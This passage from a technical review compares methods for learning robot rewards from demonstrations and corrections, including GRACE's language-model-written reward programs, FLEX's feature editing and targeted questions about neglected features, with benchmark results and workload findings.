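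A correct mask can also cause trouble if the instruction is incomplete. Suppose someone says "keep the cup upright" and also steers round the laptop without mentioning it. A mask that matches the instruction leaves out the laptop, so training discourages the reward from responding to it, even though the person demonstrated avoiding it.

### Writing the reward as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the whole reward as a Python program, including whatever features it computes. The inputs are expert trajectories and some poor ones, usually from an agent that acts at random. The search works like this:

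1. The model looks at some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. Each program gets a score for how well it separates expert states from the others, using the same formula that trains AIRL's network.
3. The search picks programs, favoring those with high scores. It shows the model each one's code, together with states that the program misjudged, and the model rewrites it.
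4. The best programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 generations.
5. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories join the poor examples, and the search resumes.

The first benchmark, BabyAI, consists of small grid worlds with instructions such as "open the red door". The table shows how often trained agents succeeded on some of the 20 levels.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
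|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort balls into two rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

Agents trained on GRACE's programs could outperform agents trained on the true reward because the true reward is given only on success, while many of the programs also reward progress. But on the matching-door task, agents trained on GRACE's program succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward, even though the best programs for BabyAI separated expert states from the others perfectly on held-out data.

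The second benchmark was a set of four simulated walking robots. With GPT-4o writing the code, GRACE scored slightly above GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of them (for example, 5,707 against 5,521 on the four-legged Ant), but below it on the humanoid (5,809 against 6,521). Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model struggled to reason about long lists of numbers. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

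The third benchmark consisted of phone tasks such as setting a timer. After 8 to 12 demonstrations per task, the programs again separated the held-out examples perfectly. Part of this separation was easy because many of the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, and a program could reject most of those by checking whether the clock app was open.

#### Can a reader spot what is missing?

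When a reward is written as code, a reader can easily check which quantities it leaves out, because a quantity the program never uses can't affect the reward. If the program for the walker's grid computes only distance and darkness, a reader can see that water is missing. They would learn little from the parameters of a neural network.

Two of GRACE's failures are of this kind. For the two-door task, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. For the sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Anyone who knew the task could find these omissions in the code and fix them by adding a trajectory in which the agent opens the doors in the wrong order or drops a ball in the wrong room. But the two-door program would look sensible to someone who had forgotten that the order mattered.

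Readable code can also be hard to understand. The published program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, refers to its inputs only by number. It rewards a positive value of input 5 and penalizes positive values of several others. A reader has to look up what these inputs measure before asking whether a feature is missing.

The comments can mislead too. The comment "Bonus for negative feature 0" describes a line that lowers the reward when entry 0 is negative. Across all the lines that use this entry, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program gives higher rewards for values near zero. We can find this error because the reward is code, but only by working through the arithmetic. Sapora and colleagues did not test how often readers notice such errors.

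### Saying which feature is unclear

A robot can also use the demonstrations to decide what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since the person may care about these features but have neglected them.

What counts as wide differs between features, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features and record the variances. For any candidate set $U$ of neglected features, the robot then computes

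$$P(U\mid\text{variances})\;\propto\;P(U)\prod_{i\in U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{neglected})\prod_{i\notin U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{attended}),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$ across the demonstrations. A language model supplies $P(U)$ by judging which features a typical person would care about, so that the robot doesn't ask about a nearby apple. The robot names the features in the most probable set ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations.

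When learning the weights, the method assumes that the person attended to the named features in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the original ones. In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method generally recovered more reward than asking about random features did.

Twelve people then gave new demonstrations on a real robot arm. The change in reward is shown below as a fraction of its range across test trajectories.

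| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the unclear feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| Nothing | −0.018 |

The gain is small and depends on the assumption about attention. When the researchers analyzed the same demonstrations without that assumption, the gain fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation therefore seems to help mainly by telling the learner what the person was attending to. It also affected people's behavior. Most people who received it said they had emphasized the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's current behavior often misidentified the problem.

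The robot can ask only about features it already has. If the designer supplied distance but not wetness, the robot would never ask about water, whatever the variances were. It can also fail to ask a necessary question about features it does have. In the garden where a tree shades the wet cells, the expert goes around them every time, so total wetness and total darkness are both zero in every demonstration. The robot would conclude that the expert had paid careful attention to both, and would not ask which one mattered.

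### Adding a feature from a typed correction

A person's own words can introduce a feature that isn't on the list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The method, called FLEX, then has a language model make up to three kinds of edit:

- **Add.** If the existing features don't cover the correction, the model names a new one and writes code to compute it.
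- **Generalize.** The model infers a broader intention and widens the features to match, for example from laptops to all electronics.
- **Mask.** The model removes features that seem irrelevant.

Demonstrations then set the weights. In the shaded garden, the correction "stay out of the water" could add wetness to the features and remove darkness. Wetness then takes the whole −20 that the two features had shared, and the learner stays out of sunlit water without any new demonstrations, as long as the map records where the water is.

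In tests with seven kinds of faulty feature list on a 9 by 9 grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible behavior and 1 is the best. An earlier method that could only add features fell to 0.59 when it needed to generalize one. A method that started with a long list and masked the irrelevant features scored 0.43 when the list also lacked a feature. A single request to rewrite the features, without the three steps, scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

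In simulated arm tasks with five corrections in a row, the methods other than FLEX got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features. Twelve participants rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only method at understanding what they meant.

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences. The model might generalize too far for someone who wants to protect one particular laptop but doesn't mind coffee near an old phone. FLEX also uses corrections only to choose features, so it ignores what they imply about weights, as when a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the robot already has that feature.

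### The work each method asks of people

Naming a feature did not make demonstrations noticeably easier to give. In Merker and colleagues' study, people pushed the same arm through the same task with or without an explanation, and their workload on a standard 0-to-100 questionnaire averaged 25.6 with one and about 28 without. The difference was not significant.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned from the original demonstrations about the features the person attended to, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. In simulation, this gave 13 percent more reward after five questions than a standard method that treated the demonstrations as informative about every feature.

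People who answered questions reported far less physical demand than the earlier group who guided the arm (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with 12 people in each group, that difference could be chance. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so choosing between trajectories may take about as much thought as demonstrating.

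No study compares all the methods on one task, but they clearly ask for different things.

| Method | What the person does | What can happen if the feature is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Chooses a feature, guides the robot along several traces, then demonstrates the task | The reward includes a noisy or mistaken feature |
| Masked IRL | Adds an instruction to each demonstration | Training discourages the reward from using a relevant input |
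| GRACE | Demonstrates the task and, ideally, reads the code | The agent copies the look of success and misses the point of the task |
| FLEX | Watches the robot, types corrections and demonstrates the task | The model removes a feature that matters or widens one too far |
| Targeted explanations | Gives new demonstrations of the named feature | The neglected feature keeps a misleading weight |
| Targeted questions | Chooses between pairs of trajectories | The robot discards something it had already learned |

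The last two rows describe the same mistake in different ways. Suppose the person neglected the laptop, but the robot names the table. With targeted explanations, the learner would keep treating the original demonstrations as careful evidence about the laptop, and so would wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about it. With targeted questions, the robot also forgets what it knew about the table. Merker and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where the learned reward was worse until the answers had replaced the lost information. Neither study with people tested such mistakes, because the robot always named the right feature.

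All four studies that asked participants to teach or correct a robot also told them what to care about. Bobu and colleagues described each feature before people taught it, both of Merker and colleagues' studies listed the four objectives, and FLEX's participants saw the desired trajectory next to the robot's. The results therefore measure how well people can convey a concern they already have. A designer who has never thought about wet ground would first have to notice that the robot's feet are wet and realize that this matters.
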